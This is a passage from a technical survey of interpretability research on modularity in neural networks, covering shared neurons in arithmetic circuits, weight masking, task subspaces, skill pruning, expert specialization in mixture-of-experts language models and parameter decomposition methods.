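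The correlations across models need some care because de Varda and colleagues scored neurons by their effect on whatever answer the model gave, and most of the answers in words were wrong. Low overlap and low accuracy may therefore be two signs of the same failure. The results for individual sums are more convincing. When the numeral circuit contributed little to a sum in words, the model almost always got it wrong, and when it contributed a lot, the model did better but could still fail. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, swapping the activations of these neurons had more effect on sums the model got right, and the relationship was much stronger than for random neurons.

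However, the circuit predicted errors no better than a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token. The two did about equally well in English, and the uncertainty measure did better in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues also say they can't tell what calculation the shared neurons perform.

Other recent studies also find a mix of shared and specific parts. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the highest-ranked neurons formed a small core common to symbols, code and word problems, while lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes the attention heads for different word relations as a general group plus further heads for each family of relations and each subtype.

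A network can also use the same parts for artificial prompts and ordinary language. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used prompts made of repeated symbols to select eight attention heads in a small model. Removing these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on a task that asked which of two claims had more supporting reports, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points. However, heads selected with one ordering of the symbols sometimes worked badly with another.

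Even when two prompts both need the same head, its activations from one prompt may not work in the other. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) tested heads that the model needed and whose activations contained readable information about the task. Moving those activations to a different prompt had no effect, pushed the answer in the wrong direction, or did no better than a control.

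### Learning which weights a function needs

Two skills can also use the same neuron but reach it through different weights. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) therefore looked for shared parts among the weights. They trained a network on a whole task, froze it, then learned a mask, a list of zeros and ones that removes or keeps each weight. Training the mask rewards good performance on one part of the task and penalises every weight it keeps. The mask can't rescale a weight, because that might create a function the network had never learned.

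They asked whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses weights when it needs one function twice. To test the first, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped less in the middle of the network than near the input and output, which suggests some specialisation.

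To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. All answers were remainders after division by 100, so guessing would be right 1% of the time. When they kept only the weights identified for the first sum in an ordinary feedforward network, accuracy was 100% on that sum and 1% on the other. When they removed those weights instead, accuracy was 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second. The network had learned addition twice. A recurrent network separated the sums even more cleanly, including when it received them one after the other and could have used the same weights for both.

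Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on the location of the inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the functions. This could help explain the heavy overlap in language models, where every task uses the same tokens for input and output. But the networks they studied were small, and nothing in the training rewarded using fewer weights, so a larger collection of tasks might encourage more reuse.

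This kind of specialisation also occurs outside arithmetic. In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues found sets of weights whose removal sharply reduced accuracy on a single class. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues grouped neurons by the strength of their connections or the similarity of their activity. These groups were more likely than random groups of the same size to matter to performance, though the average group was not always more important than a random one.

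### Separate tasks in the same neurons

Some of the clearest evidence of specialised neurons comes from recurrent networks trained on many tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering a stimulus or choosing the stronger of two. Yang and colleagues (2019) compared how much each neuron's activity varied during two tasks, using the ratio

(variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

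A neuron whose activity varies only in task A scores 1, and one whose activity varies equally in tasks A and B scores 0. In some networks, the neurons fell into clusters with scores near the extremes, and switching off a cluster harmed performance on particular tasks. In others, most neurons took part in many tasks.

The difference depended on the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's summed input into its output. Softplus outputs are always positive and stay near zero for all strongly negative inputs. Tanh outputs range between −1 and 1 and are near zero only when the input is near zero. A softplus neuron's output can therefore easily stay near zero throughout a task, which may be why softplus networks develop specialised neurons and tanh networks mostly don't.

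However, two tasks can use the same neurons and still be separate. Suppose task A uses the direction (1, 1) across two neurons and task B uses (1, −1). The activation (5, 1) is 3 times A's direction plus 2 times B's. Switching off the first neuron leaves (0, 1), which is 0.5 times A's direction minus 0.5 times B's, so both tasks are disrupted. Removing only the part along A's direction leaves (2, −2), which is still 2 times B's direction.

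Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such directions in networks trained on 11 of these cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. For each task, they learned a subspace that contained enough information to perform it, then removed that subspace at every time step. The score below is higher when removing each task's subspace harms that task and spares the other.

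| Activation function | Separate neurons | Subspaces at right angles | Subspaces at other angles allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The tasks in the tanh network appeared to have no separation when the researchers assigned whole neurons to tasks, but they were partly separate in subspaces. They were still less separate than in the softplus network, so the activation function affects how separate the tasks are as well as whether the separation lines up with neurons. The researchers chose two tasks with no computation in common, which makes this a favourable case for separation.

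Saha and colleagues also found separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for grammar and meaning in language models. They tested these by checking whether similar images or sentences lay close together in the right subspace. This shows that the information can be separated, but removing a subspace and measuring the damage gives stronger evidence about what the models use.

### Shared patterns over time

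A recurrent network can also reuse a pattern of change in its activity. For example, when a network has to remember a choice during a delay, its activity might settle into one of several stable states until the signal to respond. Driscoll and colleagues (2024) studied such patterns, as Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*. One task in their study required a choice after a delay, and another required the opposite response. When a task combined the two requirements, the network's activity combined both patterns.

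Driscoll and colleagues also found that networks performed better on a combined task if they had first trained on more of its parts. The connections between the recurrent neurons stayed frozen during the combined task, and only the input weights could change. The networks could use only the patterns they had already learned, so the benefit of earlier training is good evidence of reuse.

Shared patterns are harder to detect from similarity alone. Guilhot and colleagues trained 72 recurrent networks for each of several training schedules based on Driscoll and colleagues' design. They compared three measures of similarity, and only one gave the order expected from the networks' shared training. That measure compares how activity changes from one moment to the next, while the other two compare only the overall shape of the activity's path.

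### Skills that need other skills first

A network may never learn a skill unless it is first trained on the skill's parts. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, showed this with tasks based on parity, which is 1 if a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, as in (1, 0, 1, 1), and 0 otherwise. Each of four simple tasks was to compute the parity of a different set of four digits, ignoring the rest of the input. A composite task was to compute the parity of all 16 digits, which equals the parity of the four simple answers.

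Of the 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, usually within 200 million. None of the 40 trained on the composite task alone learned it within two billion, even though they saw far more examples of it, since only a fifth of the mixed examples were composite.

Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, even when both had about the same number of weights. This fits the natural explanation that one layer finds the four simple answers and the next combines them. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite task from the mixed examples, without a second hidden layer to combine the answers. Michaud and colleagues note that the simple tasks must also help in some other way. The experiment shows that learning one skill can depend on learning others, but not that the finished skill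 always uses the simpler ones.

The order of tasks could therefore matter a lot for a continual learner. The learner might fail at the composite task if it met that task before the simple ones, or had forgotten them by then. Michaud and colleagues didn't test this, since their networks trained on all the tasks together. They also call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that many useful systems, such as self-driving cars, learn from narrow data.

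### Cutting out one skill

If a skill needs broad training, an engineer who wants a narrow system might train a general network and then remove the other skills. Michaud and colleagues tried this on a network that had learned two separate families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and a composite one. They wanted to keep the composite skill from family A and remove the one from family B.

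They removed each hidden neuron in turn and measured how much the loss on A's composite task changed, then permanently pruned the neurons that mattered least. Accuracy on A fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of further training on A could often restore it. That was too little training to learn the skill from nothing, so some of the original mechanism must have survived. When the network had been pruned so far that A could only just recover to 98% accuracy, a little training could often partly restore B too. In some networks B was permanently lost by then, though the networks differed only in size and random starting weights.

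A second method worked better. Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained the network on A for another 10,000 steps, with a penalty equal to the sum, over all neurons, of

√(sum of the squares of the neuron's weights)

This penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero, so A's skill moves into fewer of them. Afterwards the researchers could prune more neurons, and they couldn't restore B at any level of pruning. But the method rearranges the network and makes it forget B, rather than finding a separate skill that was already there.

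The researchers also tried pruning on more natural tasks. They pruned a network that recognised handwritten digits into smaller ones that had to recognise only even digits, with 97% accuracy. Pruning needed less data than training a small network from scratch or training it to imitate the large one. Of the three methods, only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The researchers also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to predict Python code. Pruning the model and then retraining it also took less data than the alternatives, not counting the original model's training.

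This advantage doesn't show that pruning had isolated a Python skill. In one comparison, the researchers removed half the neurons and a fifth of the positions in the residual stream, choosing either the parts with the lowest scores or random ones. Choosing by score helped at first, but the difference soon disappeared, and after about 5,400 steps of retraining the loss was 1.30 either way. The pruned model seems to have benefited mainly from starting with a trained network.

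### Is the network or the method to blame?

Some of the difficulty lies in the network itself. When Michaud and colleagues removed single neurons from the parity network, some removals harmed tasks in both families, and ranking the neurons better would not change that. The skills could still be separable, since Saha and colleagues separated tasks that shared neurons, and Csordás and colleagues separated two sums by removing weights. Neurons may be the wrong unit to remove, and researchers have also tried expert layers and components learned from the weights.

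Other failures come from the method, which ranks neurons one at a time and so misses those that can replace each other. If two neurons carry the same signal and either one is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both look useless. Pruning then removes both and destroys the skill. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking was simple and that a more sophisticated method might be better at keeping one skill while removing another.

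The scores for the language model were also estimates, because removing every part in turn would have taken too long. When the researchers compared the estimates with actual removals, the correlation (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for positions in the residual stream, so the scores for those positions were almost useless for predicting the effect of removing them. The tie with random pruning may be partly due to these poor scores, so it isn't clear evidence that the Python skill is spread evenly through the model. Retraining could also have rebuilt the skill in whatever parts remained.

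Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python code, so their results can't show whether pruning removed other skills. A model that still predicts code well may also have kept much of its other knowledge.

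## Are the experts in a mixture-of-experts model skills?

Some large language models use a mixture of experts, in which most layers hold dozens or hundreds of small networks called experts, and only a few of them run for each token. The evidence is mostly against each expert holding one skill. Experts differ from one another, but a single expert usually takes part in many skills, so an inspector probably can't identify the skills a model is using just by recording which experts ran. Such a record also doesn't show which experts the answer depended on.

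### How the layer works

In an ordinary transformer layer, every token goes through the same MLP block. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with a set of experts and a router, which gives each expert a score for the current token. The layer raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. It then runs the few experts with the largest weights and adds up their outputs:

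layer output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

where x is the token's list of numbers, E₁(x) is the first expert's output and g₁ is its weight. The weight of an expert that doesn't run is zero.

Suppose four experts have the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the layer runs only the two highest-scoring experts, and they output (5, 0) and (0, 10), the result is about (3.2, 2.4). Some models rescale the chosen weights so that they add up to one. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs eight per layer for each token. Engineers use this design because it lets a model have many more parameters than it uses for any one token.

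The formula looks like a ready-made dictionary of skills, with the experts as components and the weights as a sparse code. It also resembles Ponti and colleagues' task–skill matrix, except that the router produces a new code for every token in every layer instead of one per task.

### Why training need not turn experts into skills

Training rewards the model for predicting the next token and usually also for spreading tokens evenly over the experts, which helps prevent module collapse. Neither goal requires an expert to match a subject or a skill. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) points out that the router has to send different inputs to different experts, or the experts would become duplicates. But it argues there is no reason to expect the router's divisions to match human ones unless designers add an objective for that.

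Experts and skills can differ, as a small image model shows. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, trained experts to redraw sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. With one expert for each of the five classes, the error was 16.6. When the router could divide the sketches freely, the lowest error was about 15.7, with seven experts. The learned groups resembled the classes, but they split some classes and mixed sketches from others.

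*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives two reasons why an expert in a language model might collect unrelated topics. First, there are far more narrow topics than experts, so each expert has to handle several, and topics that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference. Second, training pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, so even when a batch is mostly medical text, the router has to use all the experts and splits medicine among them. The second reason depends on small batches, and it looks weaker for OLMoE, an open model trained on batches of about four million tokens, which probably cover many subjects.

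### Four verdicts on similar models

Four studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about what experts do. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues concluded that a small "standing committee" of experts dominates whatever the subject. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee concluded that experts do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets. Lasy and colleagues found that one expert serves many unrelated topics. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found that each expert handles a mix of text, but that the neurons inside it respond clearly more to certain kinds.

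| Study | Models | Unit | Categories | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | Groups of experts | Nine subject areas | Average router weight |
| Herbst and colleagues | 12, with experts labelled in 3 | Single experts | Written labels and clusters of similar tokens | Tokens received, and the size and content of the output |
| Lasy and colleagues | 2 | Single experts | Sparse autoencoder features | Which features best predict that an expert runs |
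| Zhou and colleagues | 6 | Neurons inside experts | Nine kinds of text, by subject and format | Size of each neuron's contribution |

All four studies included a version of OLMoE, so the choice of model can't explain the whole disagreement. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and runs eight of them.

### Shared experts, separate neurons

Wang and colleagues grouped the 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, into nine areas and averaged the weight that the router gave each expert in each area. In OLMoE, any two areas shared on average about 7.5 of their top eight experts. They defined a committee as the experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the areas and had a good balance between high rank and stable rank. In the layers they describe in detail, committees of two to five experts received 30% to 70% of the total weight.

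The method may exaggerate the overlap. By default, the researchers read the router's weights only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same way, for example with "Answer:", so the overlap may partly reflect the ending rather than the subject. The researchers also found that committee members often process words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" in several areas. The committees are not very stable either, since only 39% of the original members remained when the researchers repeated the analysis of OLMoE with six experts per token instead of eight.

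Like the MLP blocks that several circuits share, the experts in a real committee may still use different neurons for each subject. Zhou and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its expert's router weight, its activation and the length of its output weight vector, then combining the results over all tokens. For each kind of text, they kept the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. In OLMoE, two samples of the same kind of text shared 74% of these neurons, while samples of two different kinds shared 24%.

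If the neurons in each OLMoE expert ranked in the same order for every kind of text, the overlap between different kinds would have been about 40%. The measured overlap was lower, so an expert used for both medicine and mathematics relies partly on different neurons for each.

Different subjects use different words, so these neurons might respond only to vocabulary. To test this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the tokens that occurred in every sample, of which there were eight for OLMoE. The overlap between different kinds of text doubled to 48%, so vocabulary matters. But the overlap within one kind rose to 86%, and about three quarters of the original gap remained. The same token therefore activates different neurons depending on the text around it.

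Experts also specialize by kind of text, though less strongly. For each kind, about 17% of OLMoE's experts contained 72% of the neurons that were important for that kind alone. These experts received 30% of the routing on new text of the same kind, compared with 17% on other kinds. The router can therefore choose an expert regularly for medical text even if much of that expert's use is on other kinds of text.

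### One narrow job or many?

Herbst and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence label for each expert from the 20 examples on which that expert had the largest effect. They measured this effect as the router weight times the length of the expert's output vector, because an expert can run and still add almost nothing. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles the names of Iranian provinces and districts.

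A second language model then used each label to distinguish ten passages where the expert was highly active from ten where other experts were. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that combines the share of chosen passages that were correct with the share of all correct passages that were found. But Lasy and colleagues point out that choosing every passage would score 0.67. The test also sampled each expert only where it was most active, so a label could score well while missing most of what the expert does.

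Lasy and colleagues looked at a wider range of what each expert does by taking the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when it would run. They sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random features. One expert ran both for certain C++ commands and for herbs and spices.

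They assume that an expert covering one domain would cover only one group. That is too strict, since a broad domain such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 groups. But the average of 11 is closer to random than to one, and the C++ and spices example doesn't fit any reasonable domain. Their own descriptions, which combined many features, scored 0.60 on OLMoE. Descriptions made with Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.31 on the same test, where choosing every passage would score 0.26. The strongest examples therefore seem to be a poor guide to when an expert runs.

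Herbst and colleagues also compared the tokens that each expert receives with the tokens that its output makes more likely. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and measured how far each expert's mix of clusters differed from the layer's average. In late layers, experts differed much more in the tokens they made more likely when the clusters were small. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains.

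However, smaller clusters tend to give higher scores whatever the experts do, because merging clusters can hide differences between an expert and its layer but can't create them. If one expert promotes only "bee" and the layer as a whole promotes "bee" and "wasp" equally, they differ when each word has its own cluster but look identical when both words are in a cluster for insects. The large gap does show that late experts favour particular tokens, but it is weaker evidence about whether each expert has a single function.

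### How the same runs give different verdicts

Suppose an expert runs 100 times on legal text and 100 times on biology text. In each subject, 80 runs are on the word "the" and 20 are on closing brackets. The expert's outputs are largest on the brackets, and it uses one group of neurons for law and another for biology.

Four ways of inspecting the same expert can give four correct but incomplete descriptions of what it does. Counting how often it runs on each subject shows no preference, so an inspector may class it as part of a "standing committee" of experts used across subjects. Counting by token suggests that it specializes in "the". Its largest outputs suggest that it closes brackets, while its neurons include two groups that each serve one subject.

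The categories can also mix several things, such as subject and format. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-form text on the same subject, the important neurons overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with more than 60% within each format. A group of neurons for "medicine" may therefore be partly a group for medical exam questions. An inspector who reads that experts do or don't specialise needs to know what the researchers counted and on what text.

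### What an inspector can conclude from routing

The firmest conclusion is that an expert that didn't run for a token added nothing to its layer's output for that token. It may still have affected the answer by running on an earlier token, because attention copies information between tokens. If an expert did run, the inspector knows that its output entered the sum, but not that the answer depended on it. The output may have been tiny, later layers may not have used it, or another expert may have supplied the same information.

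Finding out whether an expert matters requires removing it. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) removed experts from models with a specially designed router. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The expert therefore mattered to that prediction, but showing that it handles medicine would require evidence that removing it harms medical questions more than other questions, and harms them more than removing other experts does.

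*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) applied this stricter standard to a model that runs eight of 128 experts. Before removing anything, the researchers grouped experts into families by their routing and recorded what each family was supposed to do. They then compared removing each family with removing the same number of random experts. The only clean success was a group of experts for Arabic. The weight that experts received did not predict how much removing them mattered or whether the damage was limited to one ability. The experts that the model used most across subjects were redundant.

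That last result conflicts with a test by Wang and colleagues, who blocked the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. MMLU accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. But they acknowledge that they didn't compare this with blocking random or equally busy experts. They also rescaled the remaining weights. If the committee had held 70% of the total weight, rescaling would have more than tripled every other expert's weight, which could lower accuracy by itself.

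The scores also fell too far to be explained by lost knowledge alone. With the deepest committee blocked, the model answered 62% of the questions but got only about 5% of those right, whereas guessing among four options would get about 25% right. The blocking may have disrupted how the model gives its answers.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the top 10% of neurons for code, scores on two programming tests fell to 0.4% or less in all six models. Removing a random 10% lowered scores by at most about 16 points on any of their tests. The code neurons are therefore necessary for code, but the result doesn't show a separate coding skill. Each subject's set included neurons that other subjects also use, and Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on the matching subject.

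*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) used a better control for single facts. It selected experts for each question by comparing the languages in which the model answered correctly with those in which it didn't. In GLM-4.5-Air, removing these experts left the model unable to answer 69 of 381 questions (18%) in any language. Removing experts selected for a different question did only slightly more damage than removing random ones. This is good evidence that some facts depend on particular experts, although the method didn't completely remove most of the facts tested. The researchers also suggest that one expert may store several unrelated facts.

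## Can a trained network's weights be split into components?

Engineers choose a network's attention heads, neurons and experts when they design it, but training may not divide the network's computation into those same units. Parameter decomposition tries to learn better units from the weights of a single trained network, unlike the search for principal directions, which uses many models. It has recovered the expected components in small artificial networks, and in 2026 researchers applied it to all four layers of a small language model. The resulting components only roughly reproduce that model's behaviour, and in models with billions of weights, researchers have tried the method on only one matrix per model.

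### Three requirements

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets out three requirements for such components. They should add up to the network's weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The third requirement is needed to rule out a single component holding all the weights, which would meet the first two.

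Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread across several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that a single direction in the space of all the network's weights holds this fact. Changing the weights along that direction should change the output when the input requires the fact, and removing the direction entirely should not affect the output on other inputs.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, introduced in January 2025, is a method for splitting a trained network's weights into components. Each component has one number for every weight in the network, and training repeats two steps.

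1. **Estimate what matters.** For each input, the method estimates each component's importance from the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the component changes slightly.

2. **Match the output.** It adds up the *k* components with the highest estimates, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original.

One penalty keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights. Another discourages components that have a high rank or span more layers than necessary.

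Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose components they already knew. One network passed many inputs through a narrower layer, one computed more functions than it had neurons, and one spread each function over several layers. In all three, the method found a component for each input or function, with a small error. These cases favour the method because each network consisted of separate functions.

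The method needs too much memory for most real networks. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole network, so splitting a model with 67 million weights into 10,000 components would mean storing 670 billion numbers. The user also has to choose *k* without knowing in advance how many components an ordinary network needs on one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that even in toy networks, the method found the right components only within a very narrow range of settings.

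### Removing components at random

Their own method, stochastic parameter decomposition, came out in June 2025. It saves memory by making every component a rank-one part of a single matrix, like the smallest LoRA adapter. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

The method also replaces the gradient estimate with a more direct test. A component matters on an input if removing it, wholly or partly, changes the output. Suppose a layer's weights have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and these two components add up to them:

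- A is the column (1, 1) times the row (1, 0), which gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0).
- B is the column (1, −1) times the row (0, 1), which gives the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1).

For the input (3, 0), A outputs (3, 3) and B outputs (0, 0). Halving or removing B leaves the total at (3, 3), but halving A reduces it to (1.5, 1.5). The layer's output for this input therefore depends on A but not on B. For the input (0, 2) it depends only on B, and for (3, 2) it depends on both.

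The matrix also splits into its two rows, each with zeros in place of the other row. These are rank-one components too, and they add up to the same weights. But the input (3, 0) would need both, because each supplies one of the two outputs. Requiring few components therefore favours A and B if one of the input numbers is usually zero. If the two input numbers were always equal, it would favour the rows, because the second row's output would always be zero. So the decomposition depends on the data as well as the weights.

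There are far too many combinations of removals to test them all. Instead, a small network for each component predicts its importance *g*, between 0 and 1, on the current input. Training then multiplies the component by

g + (1 − g)r

where *r* is a new random number between 0 and 1. With *g* = 1 the component stays whole, and with *g* = 0 it can end up at any strength. The loss penalises any change in the network's output, the total importance of the components, and any difference between their sum and the original weights. On the input (3, 0), training can lower B's importance to 0, but has to keep A's at 1.

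Removing all the unimportant components together would be a weaker test than reducing them by different amounts. Suppose component X adds 4 to an output and component Y subtracts 4. Removing both changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. But with X at full strength and Y at half, the output is off by 2. Without testing different amounts, a decomposition could include a useful component that the network doesn't contain, along with its opposite, and still sum to the network's weights.

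Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the expected components in the same three toy networks and in two harder ones where the earlier method had failed. The user no longer has to choose *k*, but still has to balance the parts of the loss. Because each component covers only one matrix, someone also has to group the components that work together. This was easy in the toy networks because the researchers already knew which components belonged together.

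### Small transformers

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the method to text in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. The original version predicts a component's importance from one token at a time, so it could give a component the same importance for both uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". Christensen and Smith let the prediction depend on the other tokens as well, which takes more computation.

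One test used a two-layer transformer that had learned to find an earlier copy of a marker token and repeat whatever followed it. The model has to do this in two steps. It first records, at the token after the first marker, what came before that token. It then uses the final marker to look up the token with that record. The method decomposed six attention matrices and found one component in each of five, and these components carried out the two steps. The sixth matrix had 11 components, probably because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens.

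The outputs were almost the same as the original network's when only the important components were active. The attention pattern in the first layer still differed noticeably, so similar outputs don't guarantee similar activity inside the network.

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small, an older language model, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. The model used 96 components in total on these sentences. Two components in the first MLP block responded only to parts of Bryant's name, and one responded only to "Woods". Suppressing them made the model much less likely to name the right sport and left unrelated examples largely unaffected. With the "Woods" component suppressed, the model still named Tiger Woods when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf.

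This is good evidence that those directions matter for the two facts. But the total of 96 covers only what two sentences need, and we can't tell from it what else the same components do. With so little data, training can also add new computations to weights the sentences don't use. Christensen and Smith reduced this risk by replacing only some layers at a time, which stops the new parts from depending on one another.

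### A whole language model

Random removal can miss serious failures when there are many components. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant components each change an output by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. When the components are set to random strengths, the changes mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.3. Switching off only the components that push downwards moves it by 5.

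In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added a search for the most damaging combination. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, adjusts the strengths of the unimportant components step by step to change the output as much as possible, then trains the decomposition so that even these adjustments change the output little. They also penalised components that matter on many tokens, because some components had combined two unrelated jobs.

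The researchers trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. These hold about 28 million of the weights, and most of the others convert tokens into numbers and back. They allowed for 38,912 components, and about 10,000 came into use. Each token needed 205 of these on average, or about 2%.

The table shows how well the components predict the next token. A lower loss is better, and the last column gives the point in training when the original model had the same loss.

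| Components in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant components at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with some importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the components capture nearly all of the model's performance, and leaving out the rest of the weights raises the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping only the components judged important for each token, an average of 205 per token, gives much worse predictions, with a loss the original model had reached after about an eighth of its training. Adding the other components at random strengths improves the predictions, so some of those judged unimportant must contribute to them.

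The adversarial results are worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. They point out that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, because a long enough search might assemble a new computation from parts that the model never combines that way. This leaves no clear threshold for calling a decomposition faithful.

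When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count from the one above. With sparse features learned from activations, more came into use as the researchers made more available. However, the training loss has five parts to balance, and the researchers aren't confident that they chose the best ones.

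The cut-off for counting a component as active also matters. In an intruder test, a language model is given several passages and has to pick the only one on which a component isn't active. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, the components scored much better, about as well as features learned from activations.

### Components with several uses

Some of the components have more than one use. An attention head compares a query, calculated from the current token, with a key from each earlier token, and the results determine which earlier tokens it copies from. In the second layer, one query component mattered on 96.7% of tokens. It directed attention to recent tokens when combined with one key component, and to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries when combined with another, which mattered on 16% of tokens.

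When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. None of the query or key components in this layer was confined to one head. Describing a circuit as a list of whole heads, as Merullo and colleagues did, could therefore miss a computation that several heads perform together.

The researchers also traced the components behind particular predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. They identified 150 components that contributed to this prediction, and 160 that contributed to "his" after "The prince lost". The two sets shared 95 components at the same positions in the sentence, including two that responded to verbs such as "lost". A component specific to the first prompt carried information about the princess being female, and removing it changed the model's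 top prediction to "his".

An overlap of 95 is weak evidence of reuse, because the two prompts differ by only one word. A third prompt, where the model had to close an angle bracket, is a better comparison. One key component in the last layer helped carry information forward from "princess" in the first prompt and from the letter "u" in the bracket prompt. But this component matters on almost every token, so it is more like a general copying mechanism than a part that two particular skills share.

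The same experiments show that a short list of components can be misleading. Six components were enough to raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when the researchers searched for damaging combinations of the other components. With the set of 150, it fell only to 0.443. The six components can produce the right answer by themselves, but they don't include the parts of the model that suppress other answers.

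Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They chose a component that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output to favour the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples had the same effect and disturbed other predictions less than the hand edit did. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed nearby predictions less than the hand edit, but disturbed predictions elsewhere more. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers used the component to choose the training examples.

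### Tying components to activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a matrix has too many possible decompositions, and that activations can narrow the choice. In their activation-supported method, each rank-one component has a partner, a sparse feature of the activations that it reads from or writes to, and runs only when that feature is active. Training finds the features and components together by minimising

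(error in the matrix's output) + (error in the rebuilt activations)

with an average of 32 components active per token. Because training measures the first error at the matrix itself, it doesn't have to trace each component's effects through all the later layers. This makes the method more practical for large models.

Cao and colleagues compared it with the adversarial method on one matrix in each of three models, using two billion tokens of text each time. The scores below come from an intruder test in which guessing would score 0.20.

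| Model | Activation-supported | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

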